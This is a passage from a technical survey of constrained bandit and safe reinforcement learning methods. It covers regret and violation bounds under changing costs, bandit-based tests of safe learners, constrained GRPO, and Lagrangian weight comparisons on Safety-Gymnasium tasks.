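For example, suppose a run lasts 1,000 rounds, only A and D are available, and the average cost per round is limited to 0.4, which allows a total cost of 400. After round 500, D changes in one of two ways. Each entry gives the mean reward and cost.

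| Arm | Rounds 1–500 | Rounds 501–1,000, mild version | Rounds 501–1,000, harsh version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| D | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.8) |

In the mild version, playing only D costs 0.4 on average and earns 700. In the harsh version, the best feasible mix is half A and half D, which earns 450. To match the 700, the learner has to play D in all of the first 500 rounds, which uses up the entire cost budget of 400. If the harsh version follows, it can only play A from then on and finishes with 350.

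A more cautious start loses reward in the mild version. If the learner plays D in a share x of the first 500 rounds and stays within the limit overall, its regret is at least 150(1 − x) in the mild version and 200x − 100 in the harsh one. The larger of these two bounds is smallest at x ≈ 0.71, where both are about 43. The bounds grow in proportion to the length of the run, reaching about 43,000 over a million rounds, and the learner can avoid this regret only by exceeding the limit by an amount that also grows in proportion to the run. This holds even if the learner knows every number in the table and has A as a safe arm, because it cannot tell which version will follow.

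Mannor and colleagues used a game with no fixed end and a limit of 0 on average cost. The learner's first option always earns 1 and costs −1 or 1, depending on the opponent's move. Its second option earns 0 or −1 and always costs −1. The opponent makes the first option cost 1 for as long as the learner has used it more than three quarters of the time. To respect the limit, the learner must eventually reduce its use of the first option to three quarters. The opponent then makes that option cost −1 for an equal number of rounds. Always choosing the first option would have met the limit and earned 1 per round, but the learner has earned at most 7/8 per round. The opponent then repeats the cycle.

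They also found that a learner can guarantee the reward given by the highest convex curve that never rises above the benchmark reward, when both are plotted against the share of harsh moves. With one limit, this curve is the best attainable target. In their game, when the two moves are equally common, the curve gives 1/2, while the benchmark gives 1.

The difficulty comes from changing costs. If only the rewards change, the learner can still match the benchmark. The feasible mixes of arms stay the same, and each mix's reward is linear in the opponent's frequencies. The benchmark is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex.

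### Two easier targets

One way to avoid the result is to compare the learner only with choices that are feasible in every round. In the example, this limits D's share to one half, so the benchmark is 450 in both versions. The learner can match it by playing half A and half D throughout.

With this benchmark, *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret and positive violation are both of order √t, up to logarithmic factors, at every round t. The algorithm keeps a running total of past violations and penalises further violations with a weight that grows exponentially in this total. It needs no safety gap, but it requires the whole reward and cost functions after each round, not just the result of its own choice. The constants are also large, so the bound on violation falls below the largest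 possible violation only after about four million rounds.

*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposed an intermediate benchmark that must meet the budget over every window of K rounds.

The other way is to keep a demanding benchmark but aim for only a fraction of its reward. Suppose a safe arm stays at least G below the limit in every round, and no arm ever exceeds the limit by more than 1. By the earlier formula for mixing in a safe arm, a mix that plays the safe arm with probability 1/(1 + G) and any other arm with probability G/(1 + G) is within the limit in every round. It earns at least G/(1 + G) of the other arm's reward, so the learner can aim for this fraction of the best reward available without any limit. *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* proves that no algorithm whose violation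 grows more slowly than the number of rounds can guarantee a larger fraction on all problems.

With G = 0.4, the fraction is only 2/7, which guarantees 200 of the 700 that D earns in the example. A alone earns 200. Costs in the example exceed the limit by at most 0.4, and using this bound raises the fraction to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4) = 1/2 and the guarantee to 350. The corresponding mix, half A and half D, earns 450, with 350 from D and 100 from A.

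### One algorithm for fixed and changing costs

The repeated game between an algorithm that chooses arms and one that sets the multiplier can handle both fixed and changing costs, so a designer doesn't need to know in advance which case applies. The earlier guarantee for fixed costs relies on the best mix of arms incurring no net penalty at any multiplier.

When costs change, the multiplier may be high in the rounds when the best mix exceeds the limit. That mix then has a poor penalised score, and matching it guarantees little reward. The mix with the safe arm is within the limit in every round, so its penalised score, which counts the unused part of the limit as a gain, is at least its reward for any value of the multiplier. The same algorithm therefore has regret of order √T against the full optimum when costs are fixed, and against a fraction of it when they change.

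*Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to budgets that can refill. If the budget allows b per round and a "do nothing" action returns at least β to the budget each round, the guaranteed fraction is (b + β)/(1 + β). With b = 0.4, this fraction is 0.4 without refilling and 0.5 when β = 0.2.

### Keeping the multiplier bounded

The penalties are part of the arm-chooser's payoff, so its regret bound grows with the multiplier. A designer who knows the safety gap G can cap the multiplier at 1/G. Without a cap, a slow arm-chooser may keep exceeding the limit while the multiplier rises, and the larger payoffs then weaken its regret bound. If costs are fixed, the learner could estimate G in an initial test phase, but if costs can change later, the early rounds provide little information about G.

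A cap does not solve every problem either. *No-Regret is not enough!* gives an example with three phases, here of 300 rounds each. A safe arm always earns 0 and costs G less than the limit. Two other arms cost exactly the limit in the first two phases. One earns 1 per round in the first phase, and the other earns 1 per round in the second. In the last phase, both earn 0 and exceed the limit by 1.

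A learner that plays the right arm in each of the first two phases earns a reward of 600. Suppose G = 0.4 and the multiplier is 0 for the first 600 rounds and 1 afterwards. The learner can then play a harmful arm throughout the last phase, lose 300 in penalties, and still finish with a penalised total of 300. The safe arm's total is 120 and the other two arms' totals are 0, so the learner has no regret over the whole run, even though it exceeds the limit by a total of 300. If the multiplier were at its cap of 1/G = 2.5 in the last phase, the learner could still play a harmful arm in 57% of that phase without regret, for a total excess of 120.

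The remedy is to require low regret on every interval of rounds, a property called weak adaptivity. The learner then has to do nearly as well as the safe arm over the last 300 rounds alone, so it cannot rely on its earlier gains.

The same property keeps the multiplier bounded. If λ stays above 1/G for a while, the safe arm gains more than 1 per round from its unused cost, while no arm can earn a reward above 1. To match the safe arm, the learner must bring its average cost below the limit, which lowers λ. The price-setter uses small steps so that λ cannot rise far before the learner adapts. With m limits, the multipliers sum to at most 13m/G at any time, with high probability. For one limit and a gap of G = 0.4, this bound is 32.5, which is 13 times the usual cap of 1/G, but the algorithm does not need to know G.

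With K arms, a safety gap of G and fixed costs, the regret is at most of order (m²/G²)√(KT) and the net violation is at most of order (m²/G)√(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving G makes the regret bound four times as large. The same bounds hold with adversarial costs, but the regret is then measured against the fraction G/(1 + G) of the best unconstrained reward.

### Estimating costs without a multiplier

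Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, drop the multiplier. In each round, their learner takes three steps:

1. Estimate each arm's cost as a weighted average of past observations, minus a margin.
2. Find all the mixes that appear feasible at these estimates.
3. Choose a mix from this set with a variant of EXP3, then play an arm drawn from it.

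The weights have to suit both fixed costs, for which the ordinary average is best, and changing costs, for which recent observations should count more. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, which extends the method to problems with several states, makes the weights depend on the total violation so far. The nth observation moves the estimate a fraction (1 + Γ)/n of the way towards the observed cost. Γ is zero until the total violation passes a threshold, then grows with the violation up to a maximum. If an arm's estimated cost is 0.2 and its hundredth observation is 0.8, the estimate rises to 0.206 when Γ = 0 and to 0.26 when Γ = 9.

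With fixed costs, all truly feasible mixes very probably remain in the set, so the regret is of order √T even if no mix is strictly below the limit. With adversarial costs, the set always contains the mixes that play the safe arm with probability 1/(1 + G), which again guarantees the fraction G/(1 + G). This guarantee requires a single arm that is safe in every round. A mix that is always safe is not enough, because the learner estimates the costs of the mix's arms from different rounds. The bounds grow only logarithmically with the number of limits m, whereas the bounds in the last section of the argument on multipliers contain m².

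### Guarantees that weaken gradually

Both kinds of algorithm lose their guarantee against the full optimum as soon as costs change, even slightly. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) replaces this sudden loss with bounds that depend on how much the costs change, measured by a corruption level, written Z here. For one limit, Z is the distance between the arms' mean costs and the best-fitting fixed costs, summed over all rounds. If one arm's cost is 0.4 higher than usual in 30 rounds of a long run, Z is 12. In the mild version of the two-arm example, Z is 400.

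The benchmark is again the best fixed mix that meets the limits over the whole run, and rewards may change arbitrarily. If the learner sees the rewards and costs of all arms after each round, and some mix stays at least G below every limit throughout, then

R(T) ≤ 4 log₂(T)√(T ln(KT)) + 4√(T ln(TK/δ)) + (2Z/G) log₂(T),

V⁺(T) ≤ 16√(T ln(TKm/δ)) + 2 + 2Z + Z ln T.

The first bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ and the second with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm does not need Z as an input.

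The proof combines the best mix with the safe one. The corruption may make the best mix appear infeasible in round t, but a combination that gives the best mix weight G/(G + 2Z/t) still appears feasible. With G = 0.4 and Z = 100, this weight is 0.67 at round 1,000 and 0.995 at round 100,000. The comparison therefore approaches the full optimum instead of staying at a fixed fraction of it.

Corruption does more damage if the learner sees only the reward and cost of the arm it plays, because a few misleading observations can distort the estimate for a rarely played arm. The learner therefore starts by playing every arm about √T times. One arm must now be strictly safe in every round. The positive violation is still of order √T + Z, but the regret is of order √T + Z√T.

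The next table evaluates the full bounds for a million rounds, four arms, one limit, G = 0.4 and δ = 0.05.

| Corruption Z | Regret, all arms seen | Positive violation, all arms seen | Regret, played arm seen | Positive violation, played arm seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328,000 | 68,000 | 58,000 | 260,000 |
| 100 | 338,000 | 70,000 | 558,000 | 266,000 |
| 1,000 | 428,000 | 84,000 | no useful bound | 320,000 |

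The regret bound in the first row is lower for the algorithm that sees less only because the proof for the other algorithm is looser. With a corruption of 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.1%, the regret bound under ordinary bandit feedback exceeds a million. Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some extra loss is unavoidable in this case but have not proved it. If the learner knew Z, it could achieve order √T + Z for both measures.

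### A benchmark that moves

A fixed mix can be a poor benchmark when the best treatment changes every month. Si Salem (2026), in *Bandits in Flux*, instead compares the learner with the best sequence of mixes, each feasible in its own round. Let P be the total change in this sequence, where a complete switch between two arms counts as 2, and let U be the total change in rewards, taking the largest change of any arm in each round. The algorithm, BCOMD, is a primal-dual method with gradual updates. If it knows P and U, its regret is at most of order

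min{√(PT), U^(1/3)T^(2/3)},

and its expected net violation is at most of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret matches a known lower bound. If P and U are unknown, a version that combines several copies of the algorithm has regret of order min{√P·T^(2/3), U^(1/3)T^(7/9)} and the same order of violation. With ten complete switches in a million rounds, P = 20 and the terms in P are about 4,500 and 45,000.

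The regret bound weakens gradually as the best feasible mix changes more over time, while the bound on violation stays the same. Rounds with costs below the limit can still offset rounds with costs above it. The theorem assumes that the sequence is set in advance and that the cost of some mix stays at least G below the limit in every round.

The algorithm needs G to set its step sizes, which are extremely small in the theorem. With the four arms, fixed means and G = 0.4, a learner that started with equal probabilities would raise D's probability only from 25% to about 27% in a million rounds. The theorem is therefore of little use for runs of ordinary length.

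In the experiment, Si Salem chose much larger step sizes by grid search. The test used 25 arms with noisy rewards and costs, and shifted their values by five positions six times. BCOMD had lower total losses and lower violation than R-GP-UCB, an earlier method that handles change by restarting its estimates. The experiment covered only one synthetic environment and one competitor, and did not include the version for unknown P and U. The paper gives the interval between shifts as 200 rounds in the text but 2,000 in a caption. The shortest restart window tried for R-GP-UCB was 2,000 rounds, so if the values shifted every 200 rounds, none of the windows tried was short enough to track the changes.

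## Using a bandit to test a safe learning method

In most control tasks, nobody knows the best possible policy. If a simulated robot scores 80 points and slightly exceeds its cost limit, a tester can't tell whether 80 is close to the maximum or whether a better method could have scored 90 within the limit. With the four arms, the linear program gives the optimal policy in advance, which is to choose B half the time and D half the time, with a reward of 0.7 and a multiplier of 1. A tester can therefore measure exactly how far a method ends up from the optimum.

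Bandit runs are also short enough to repeat many times. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, advises researchers to start with the simplest task, where an experiment ideally takes less than five minutes. Faulty learning code usually runs without an error message, and the agent just fails to learn. Achiam adds that code with a serious bug sometimes works in one environment, so one success doesn't show that the code is correct. For example, at a limit of 0.6, a primal-dual loop that changes λ in the wrong direction keeps it at 0 and plays D throughout, which is optimal. At a limit of 0.4, the same loop still plays D throughout and exceeds the limit in every round.

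Finally, a tester can change one number in the example, recalculate the optimum and see how that number alone affects the method. In a robot task, by contrast, a tighter limit may also change which places the robot visits and what it learns there.

### A test on the four arms

The tester first runs the method with the true mean rewards and costs, so that any fault comes from the optimisation. The tester then runs it with many random seeds, and this time the learner has to estimate the means from random rewards and costs. The tester logs the mix and λ in every round and uses them to calculate the regret, both violations, the average policy and the last policy.

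Regret and violations should be calculated from the true means, even when the learner sees only random outcomes. Over 1,000 rounds, chance alone gives the total cost of the even mix a standard deviation of about 15, which is more than the net violation of 10 that the basic primal-dual loop builds up.

The next table gives baselines for 1,000 rounds with known means and an average cost limit of 0.4. The loop uses η = 0.1.

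| Baseline | Regret | Net violation | Positive violation | Average policy | Last policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mix | 0 | 0 | 0 | half B, half D | half B, half D |
| Fixed weight of 0.9 | −200 | 200 | 200 | D | D |
| Fixed weight of 1.1 | 200 | −200 | 0 | B | B |
| Safe arm only | 500 | −400 | 0 | A | A |
| Primal-dual loop | −10 | 10 | 105 | 47.5% B, 52.5% D | D |

A new method should come closer to the first row than the fixed weights do; otherwise, adjusting the multiplier has gained nothing. The primal-dual loop looks good on regret, net violation and average policy, but its positive violation and last policy show that it alternates between B and D. The path of λ helps explain such results, because the average cost can be near the limit whether the multiplier is steady or swings widely.

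The log also provides a check on the code that produced it. Only A and C have a Lagrangian gap, and both gaps are 0.1, so regret plus net violation must equal 0.1 times the total number of plays of A and C, whatever the learner does. If the logged numbers don't satisfy this equation, the code has a bug.

### Four variations

| Variation | Change to the example | Best mix | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety gap | A costs 0.39 instead of 0 | half B, half D | 1 |
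| Rare large costs | D costs 60 in one play out of a hundred, otherwise 0 | half B, half D | 1 |
| Rescaled rewards | All rewards are 100 times as large | half B, half D | 100 |
| No tie at λ* | The limit is 0.2 instead of 0.4 | B | any value from 1 to 1.5 |

The narrow gap helps identify methods that are safe only because they hardly explore. If A is the only arm the learner knows to be safe, it can initially give an untested arm a share of at most 0.01/0.61, or 1.6%, compared with 40% in the original example. A learner that stays with A never violates the constraint, so its failure to explore shows only in its regret and average policy. The lower bound of Pacchiano and colleagues implies that some slowdown is unavoidable, so the fair comparison is with other safe methods at the same gap. The narrow gap also tests methods that cap the multiplier at 1 divided by the gap. The cap rises from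 2.5 to 100 although λ* is still 1, and the larger penalties this allows can make the learner's estimates much noisier.

Tests with rare large costs can show that a learner's confidence margins assume the wrong range. D's mean cost is still 0.6, but in 37% of runs its first 100 plays are all harmless. If those plays all fall within the first 1,000 rounds, the UCB1 margin is then at most about 0.37. The upper estimate of D's cost is therefore below the limit of 0.4, and a learner designed to be cautious treats D as safe. A margin that allows for costs up to 60 has to be sixty times as wide, and the learner needs 3,600 times as many plays to shrink it to the old width.

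The same variation disrupts the basic loop if the multiplier responds to observed costs. With a step size of η = 0.1, a single cost of 60 raises λ by almost 6, and the learner plays A for about a hundred rounds or more while λ comes down. After it returns to D, the harmless plays soon bring λ to zero. λ can't fall any further, so additional safe rounds don't offset later costs. If the other arms' costs stay at their means, the long-run reward is about 0.52 and the cost about 0.27. Reducing η to 0.001 mostly fixes this, but the learner then starts with more than 4,000 rounds of D on average.

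Rescaling the rewards shows which settings depend on units. Recording rewards per hundred patients doesn't change the treatments, but λ now has to reach 100. The learner still raises λ by only 0.02 each time it plays D, so it would play D throughout a test of 1,000 rounds. If λ were capped at 2.5, a limit chosen for rewards between 0 and 1, the learner would play D forever. Dividing the original rewards by 100 instead makes the steps too large, so the learner alternates between D and A, as it did with a step size of 10.

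The original example has a tie at λ*, so the last variation removes it. At a limit of 0.2, both the basic loop and a fixed weight of 1.1 settle on the optimum, B. A method that passes only at 0.2 can find a good arm but may not be able to keep to a mix of arms, which is a serious fault if the designer plans to deploy the last policy.

### From a bandit to sequences of decisions

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) develops a safe learning method on a linear bandit before extending it to episodes of H decisions. The method is meant to keep the expected total cost within a limit in every episode. In the bandit, where an episode is a single decision, it combines high estimates of reward with cautious estimates of safety, as OPB does.

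Early in learning, the cautious estimates may rule out every mix, including the safe one. Earlier bandit methods avoid this by treating the safe action as a known vector, but in a sequential task the safe behaviour is a whole policy and has no such vector. Kitamura and colleagues therefore replaced this technique in the bandit with a rule that would carry over to sequential tasks. Their method follows the safe policy whenever the margin on that policy's cost exceeds half the safety gap.

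Suppose A is the safe policy and the gap is 0.4. The learner plays A until its margin is at most 0.2. A's measured average cost may then be too high by one margin, and the learner adds a second margin to it, so the estimate exceeds A's true cost by at most 0.4. From then on, the cautious problem has at least one solution. Every play of A narrows the margin, so the number of these forced plays grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

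Three parts of the bandit method carried over to sequential tasks: the pairing of optimistic reward with cautious cost, the limited use of the safe policy, and a larger reward bonus to compensate for the caution. The main tool in the proof also carried over. It mixes the safe policy with the best policy, and this mix looks feasible and promising enough to keep the learner exploring.

The optimisation step did not carry over from bandits to sequential tasks. With a few arms, it is a small linear program, but in sequential tasks the program grows with the number of states. With 100 states, its matrices would have needed at least ten billion entries. The estimated value of each step also depends on the estimate for the next, so the learner has to clip each estimate to a plausible range to stop errors from spreading. The clipped values are no longer linear in how often the policy visits each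 state, so the usual Lagrangian argument fails.

Kitamura and colleagues added a softmax policy that scores each action by its optimistic reward plus λ times its cautious estimate of safety. In each episode, the learner repeatedly halves a range of candidate values to search for a small λ that meets the limit. If even the largest candidate does not meet it, the learner uses the safe policy. The softmax makes the cost change gradually with λ, which avoids the jump that made this search fail for the four arms. With exact values, raising λ never makes the policy less safe, but with estimated values it can. The proof therefore bounds the estimates above and below by true values.

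The leading term of the regret bound is √(d³T)/G in the bandit and H⁴√(d⁵T)/G in the sequential task, where d is the number of features, T is the number of rounds or episodes, H is the number of steps per episode, and G is the safety gap. With five features and four steps, the sequential term is 1,280 times as large, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The regret bounds of all comparable safe methods include the factor 1/G, and it is unknown whether a better method could avoid it. The sequential result also covers only one limit and a fixed starting state, and it assumes that the learner knows the rewards and costs and must learn only how actions change the state.

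The experiments again used problems small enough for the researchers to calculate the optimum. One had five states, three actions and four steps. Another simulated media streaming, with a fast service, a slow service and a limit on how often the station could use the fast one. The third had 100 states. Over 10 random seeds, the method did not violate the constraint in any of the three problems, while the violation from an earlier method by Ghosh and colleagues kept growing. The learner stopped using the safe policy after about 10,000 episodes. Kitamura and colleagues chose the margins by hand and kept them fairly small, so the results are more direct evidence for the method's design than for the exact settings in the theorem.

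### A grid with lava and a battery

In another case, a small problem exposed a fault in a method for training large models. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) fine-tunes language models without a separate network to estimate values. The learner samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and scores each one by

(R − group mean)/(group standard deviation),

where R is its reward. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, added cost limits and Lagrange multipliers to GRPO. The obvious way is to subtract the weighted costs from the reward and then standardise the result, but they found that this distorts the weights.

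The test used a grid of 10 by 10 tiles. An agent starts at a random tile and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a random goal within 80 steps. Lava covers 20% of the tiles, and stepping on it incurs a cost of 1. The agent's battery loses 5% of its charge per step, and a further penalty applies when the charge falls below 10%. The agent can recharge by 20% per step by staying still. It observes its own position, the goal, the battery level and the lava in the surrounding 5 by 5 tiles. Training a small neural network for 512,000 episodes took about three hours for all five random seeds on 16 processor cores.

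With fixed weights, Girgis and colleagues varied the lava weight from 0 to 1. When they combined reward and costs before standardising, even a weight of 0.01 reduced lava visits to nearly the minimum. Their analysis explains why. If σₖ is the standard deviation of cost k within the group and σ_S that of the combined score, the weight that actually acts on the standardised cost is

λₖσₖ/σ_S.

Suppose all eight episodes in a group reach the goal and one of them touches lava. With a lava weight of 0.01, seven episodes have a combined score of 1 and one has 0.99. After standardising, the seven get about 0.38 and the one that touched lava gets −2.65. A weight of 1 gives exactly the same numbers. When the rewards in a group are equal, a small positive lava weight has as much effect as a large one.

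The four arms could expose this fault even without a grid. If the learner almost always plays D, all eight patients benefit in 43% of groups. In those groups, the update depends only on side effects, however small their weight.

The fix is to standardise the reward and each cost separately, then combine them using the multipliers. In the example, the episode that touched lava then gets a penalty of 0.01 × 2.65, or about 0.03, instead of 2.65. Raising one multiplier still reduces the others, because Girgis and colleagues make the weights add up to 1, but it no longer changes a shared denominator.

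They then limited the lava and low-battery costs to 0.01 each and let the multipliers adjust. With the combined score, both costs fell close to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. At one point, the effective weights on the goal and on lava swapped order. With separate standardisation, the costs rose towards their limits, leaving the agent more freedom to reach the goal, and the results varied less between seeds.

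The repair does not restore the original Lagrangian, because each weight now applies to standard deviations instead of units of cost. In large groups drawn from the even mix of B and D, the cost weight must be about 1.07 times the reward weight to match a penalty of 1 per side effect. If the learner plays only D, it must be about 1.63 times the reward weight. The right ratio therefore changes with the policy, and a designer cannot simply set the ratio to a known λ*.

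Girgis and colleagues also tested the repair on larger problems. In the driving task, a 3-billion-parameter model planned four seconds of driving, with targets of 99% for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction. In the mathematics task, models of three sizes had to give short answers while meeting minimum rates for correctness and format. The table shows the overall driving score and the share of correct answers. PPO-Lagrangian is a primal-dual method that trains a separate network to estimate values.

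| Test | GRPO, combined before standardising | GRPO, standardised separately | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, recorded scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| Driving, synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 | 0.536 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.640 | 0.712 | 0.604 |
| Mathematics, 3 billion parameters | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 0.731 | 0.887 | 0.891 |

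Separate standardisation was better than the combined score in every row, so the grid predicted the direction of the effect, but not how well the models would meet their limits on new problems. The required rates of correct answers were 75%, 90% and 95% for the three sizes. The models met these rates on the training problems but reached only 71%, 80% and 89% on the test problems. On recorded driving scenes, the repaired method stayed on the road in 92.8% of cases, compared with 88.7% for the combined score, but this was still below the target.

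### What a bandit leaves out

Playing a bandit arm has no effect on which arms are available next. In a sequential task, a harmless action may lead to a state where every further action is harmful, so success on a bandit is not evidence that a method can explore such a task safely.

Costs in the four-arm example arrive immediately, so the example doesn't test how a method handles delay. Suppose each side effect appears 50 rounds after treatment, and the basic loop updates λ only when the cost becomes known. The learner then plays D for 100 rounds instead of 50, and λ keeps rising to 2 because the costs of earlier treatments are still arriving. A tester can add this delay to a bandit, but it is harder to reproduce an episode of many actions in which the learner does not know which one caused the harm.

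Each arm also has its own probability of being chosen, while a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so learning about one can change its behaviour in another. Lu and colleagues tested several methods on a small task in which an agent walks near a cliff. When the policy was a table, ReLOAD and a regularised method by Ding and colleagues both converged, although ReLOAD oscillated at first. When a policy with 60 features replaced the table, ReLOAD and the version of the regularised method for such policies performed poorly. The augmented Lagrangian method, which Lu and colleagues had proposed, converged in both cases. Stable learning on separate arms is therefore weak evidence that a network's last policy will be stable.

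The most important limitation may be that the tester decides what counts as harm. Suppose B also causes an unrecorded late side effect in 30% of the patients who receive it, none of whom had the recorded one. The even mix still has a recorded cost of 0.4, but it harms 55% of patients. The learner can still appear perfect on regret, violations and λ. A bandit test can therefore show that a learner controls the cost it receives, but not that this cost captures the harm that matters.

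### Passing and failing

A bandit with safety costs is a constrained Markov decision process with one state, so a method that fails on it cannot work for all such processes. If the mean rewards and costs are known and the tester has ruled out bugs, the failure cannot be due to bad luck or poor exploration. The method may still be useful in larger tasks if they have enough curvature to dampen its oscillations. A slow method may also fail because the run is too short. On the tabular version of the cliff task, Lu and colleagues could not get the regularised method of Müller and colleagues to reach the optimal policy, although that method has been proved to converge in a related setting.

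Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because many unsound methods can also solve an easy problem. Suppose 95% of sound methods pass a test and half of unsound ones do. If a method has an even chance of being sound, passing raises that chance to about 66%, while failing lowers it to about 9%. These rates are illustrative, but easy tests typically have this imbalance. Adding variations of the test strengthens the evidence from a pass only if they catch different faults. Ten versions of the example with the same units and no tie would mostly repeat the same test.

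## Lagrangian methods in larger control tasks

A constrained Markov decision process is a constrained bandit with states. At each step, the learner sees a state s, chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a), and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Rewards and costs k steps ahead are multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The learner wants a policy that maximizes the expected total discounted reward while keeping the expected total discounted cost within the limit τ.

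### What survives the move from arms to states

If there are finitely many states and the learner knows all the probabilities, the best policy still solves a linear program. The unknowns are now visit frequencies x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ τ, x(s, a) ≥ 0, and

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s.

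Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The last condition balances departures from each state against starts and arrivals. With a single state, it only fixes the sum of the frequencies at 1/(1 − γ), and the program is the four-arm program on a different scale.

The same constraint-counting argument shows that, with one cost limit, some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and takes a fixed action in every other state. Strong duality holds, as it does for any such linear program, and Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning more generally.

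A robot's state includes continuous quantities such as joint angles and distances, so there are too many state-action frequencies to list, and a neural network represents the policy instead. The network may be unable to represent the best policy. The policy's reward is not concave in the network's parameters, so training can stop at a local optimum. The learner also has to estimate the current cost from a batch of episodes. The computed value of the dual function g(λ) is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the best feasible reward only if the learner finds the best policy at that λ. If training ends with a worse policy, the value may be too low to be an upper bound.

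### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. Two years later, Achiam proposed constrained learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. His earlier algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, was guaranteed to nearly meet the cost limits after every update, but it showed weaknesses in Safety Gym. Simple Lagrangian methods performed well there, which led to the work on PID control.

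Ray and colleagues also noted that safety requirements saturate, meaning that once the cost is within the limit, reducing it further brings no benefit. In 2023, Ji and colleagues released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which includes tasks with speed limits and is now one of the most widely used benchmarks in the field.

### Twenty-five weights on eight tasks

For several years, researchers compared Lagrangian methods on such tasks without knowing how much reward was achievable at a given cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimated this by brute force on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a simple robot called Point moves around a plane and has to avoid hazards. In the other four, simulated jointed bodies run as fast as possible under a speed limit.

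For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10, using ten random seeds per weight. They then compared three methods at two cost limits per task: the best fixed weight, the ordinary gradient update of the multiplier, and PID control. Across the eight tasks, this made 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, which took about 57,000 processor-core hours. All runs used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy changes in each update.

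The frontiers differ in shape. On PointCircle1, reward rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and hardly at all after that. On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. On Hopper, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. As with the four arms, a true frontier can't get steeper as cost rises, because policies can be mixed. Some of the Hopper policies must therefore be worse than a mix of two others, unless smoothing across seeds has distorted the curve.

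The measured frontier also depends on the learning algorithm, whereas in the four-arm example it depends only on the arms. In preliminary runs on PointCircle1, soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, produced a frontier with a worse trade-off between reward and cost than PPO's.

The next table gives the best fixed weight and the average reward and cost of each method over the last 5% of training.

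| Task and cost limit | Best fixed weight | Fixed: reward, cost | Gradient: reward, cost | PID: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1, 10 | 1.07 | 43.4, 3.9 | 42.4, 9.6 | 41.3, 4.1 |
| PointCircle1, 25 | 0.80 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| PointGoal1, 10 | 4.67 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 2.31 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| PointButton1, 10 | 7.95 | 0.3, 11.4 | 0.5, 7.8 | 3.8, 15.6 |
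| PointButton1, 25 | 4.33 | 3.8, 14.1 | 5.6, 26.7 | 5.4, 24.9 |
| Walker2d, 25 | 1.19 | 2,669, 3.0 | 3,128, 22.6 | 3,132, 29.8 |
| Walker2d, 400 | 0.53 | 4,334, 410 | 3,400, 382 | 4,089, 418 |

As in the four-arm example, the right weight depends on the limit. It was lower at the looser limit in all eight tasks, as the theory predicts. However, the selection method makes this result likely because it searches for the weight at which the cost crosses the limit. The right weight also varies between tasks, from 0.73 on PointPush1 to 4.33 on PointButton1 at a limit of 25.

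Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, so both have equal influence at a weight of 1. The true multiplier for a mix of A and B is 1.5. With the rescaling and exact gradients, however, reward and cost would balance at a weight of 1, the same weight as for a mix of B and D. A weight of 7.95 on PointButton1, for example, therefore doesn't mean that a unit of cost is worth 7.95 units of reward.

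### No update rule won throughout

Among methods whose average cost met the limit, the gradient update earned the most reward in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, PID in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining combination, PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. In total, the fixed weight and PID each exceeded the limit in seven combinations, and the gradient update in four. The gradient update never exceeded the limit by more than 2.8, while PID reached 27.5 on PointGoal1 with a limit of 10.

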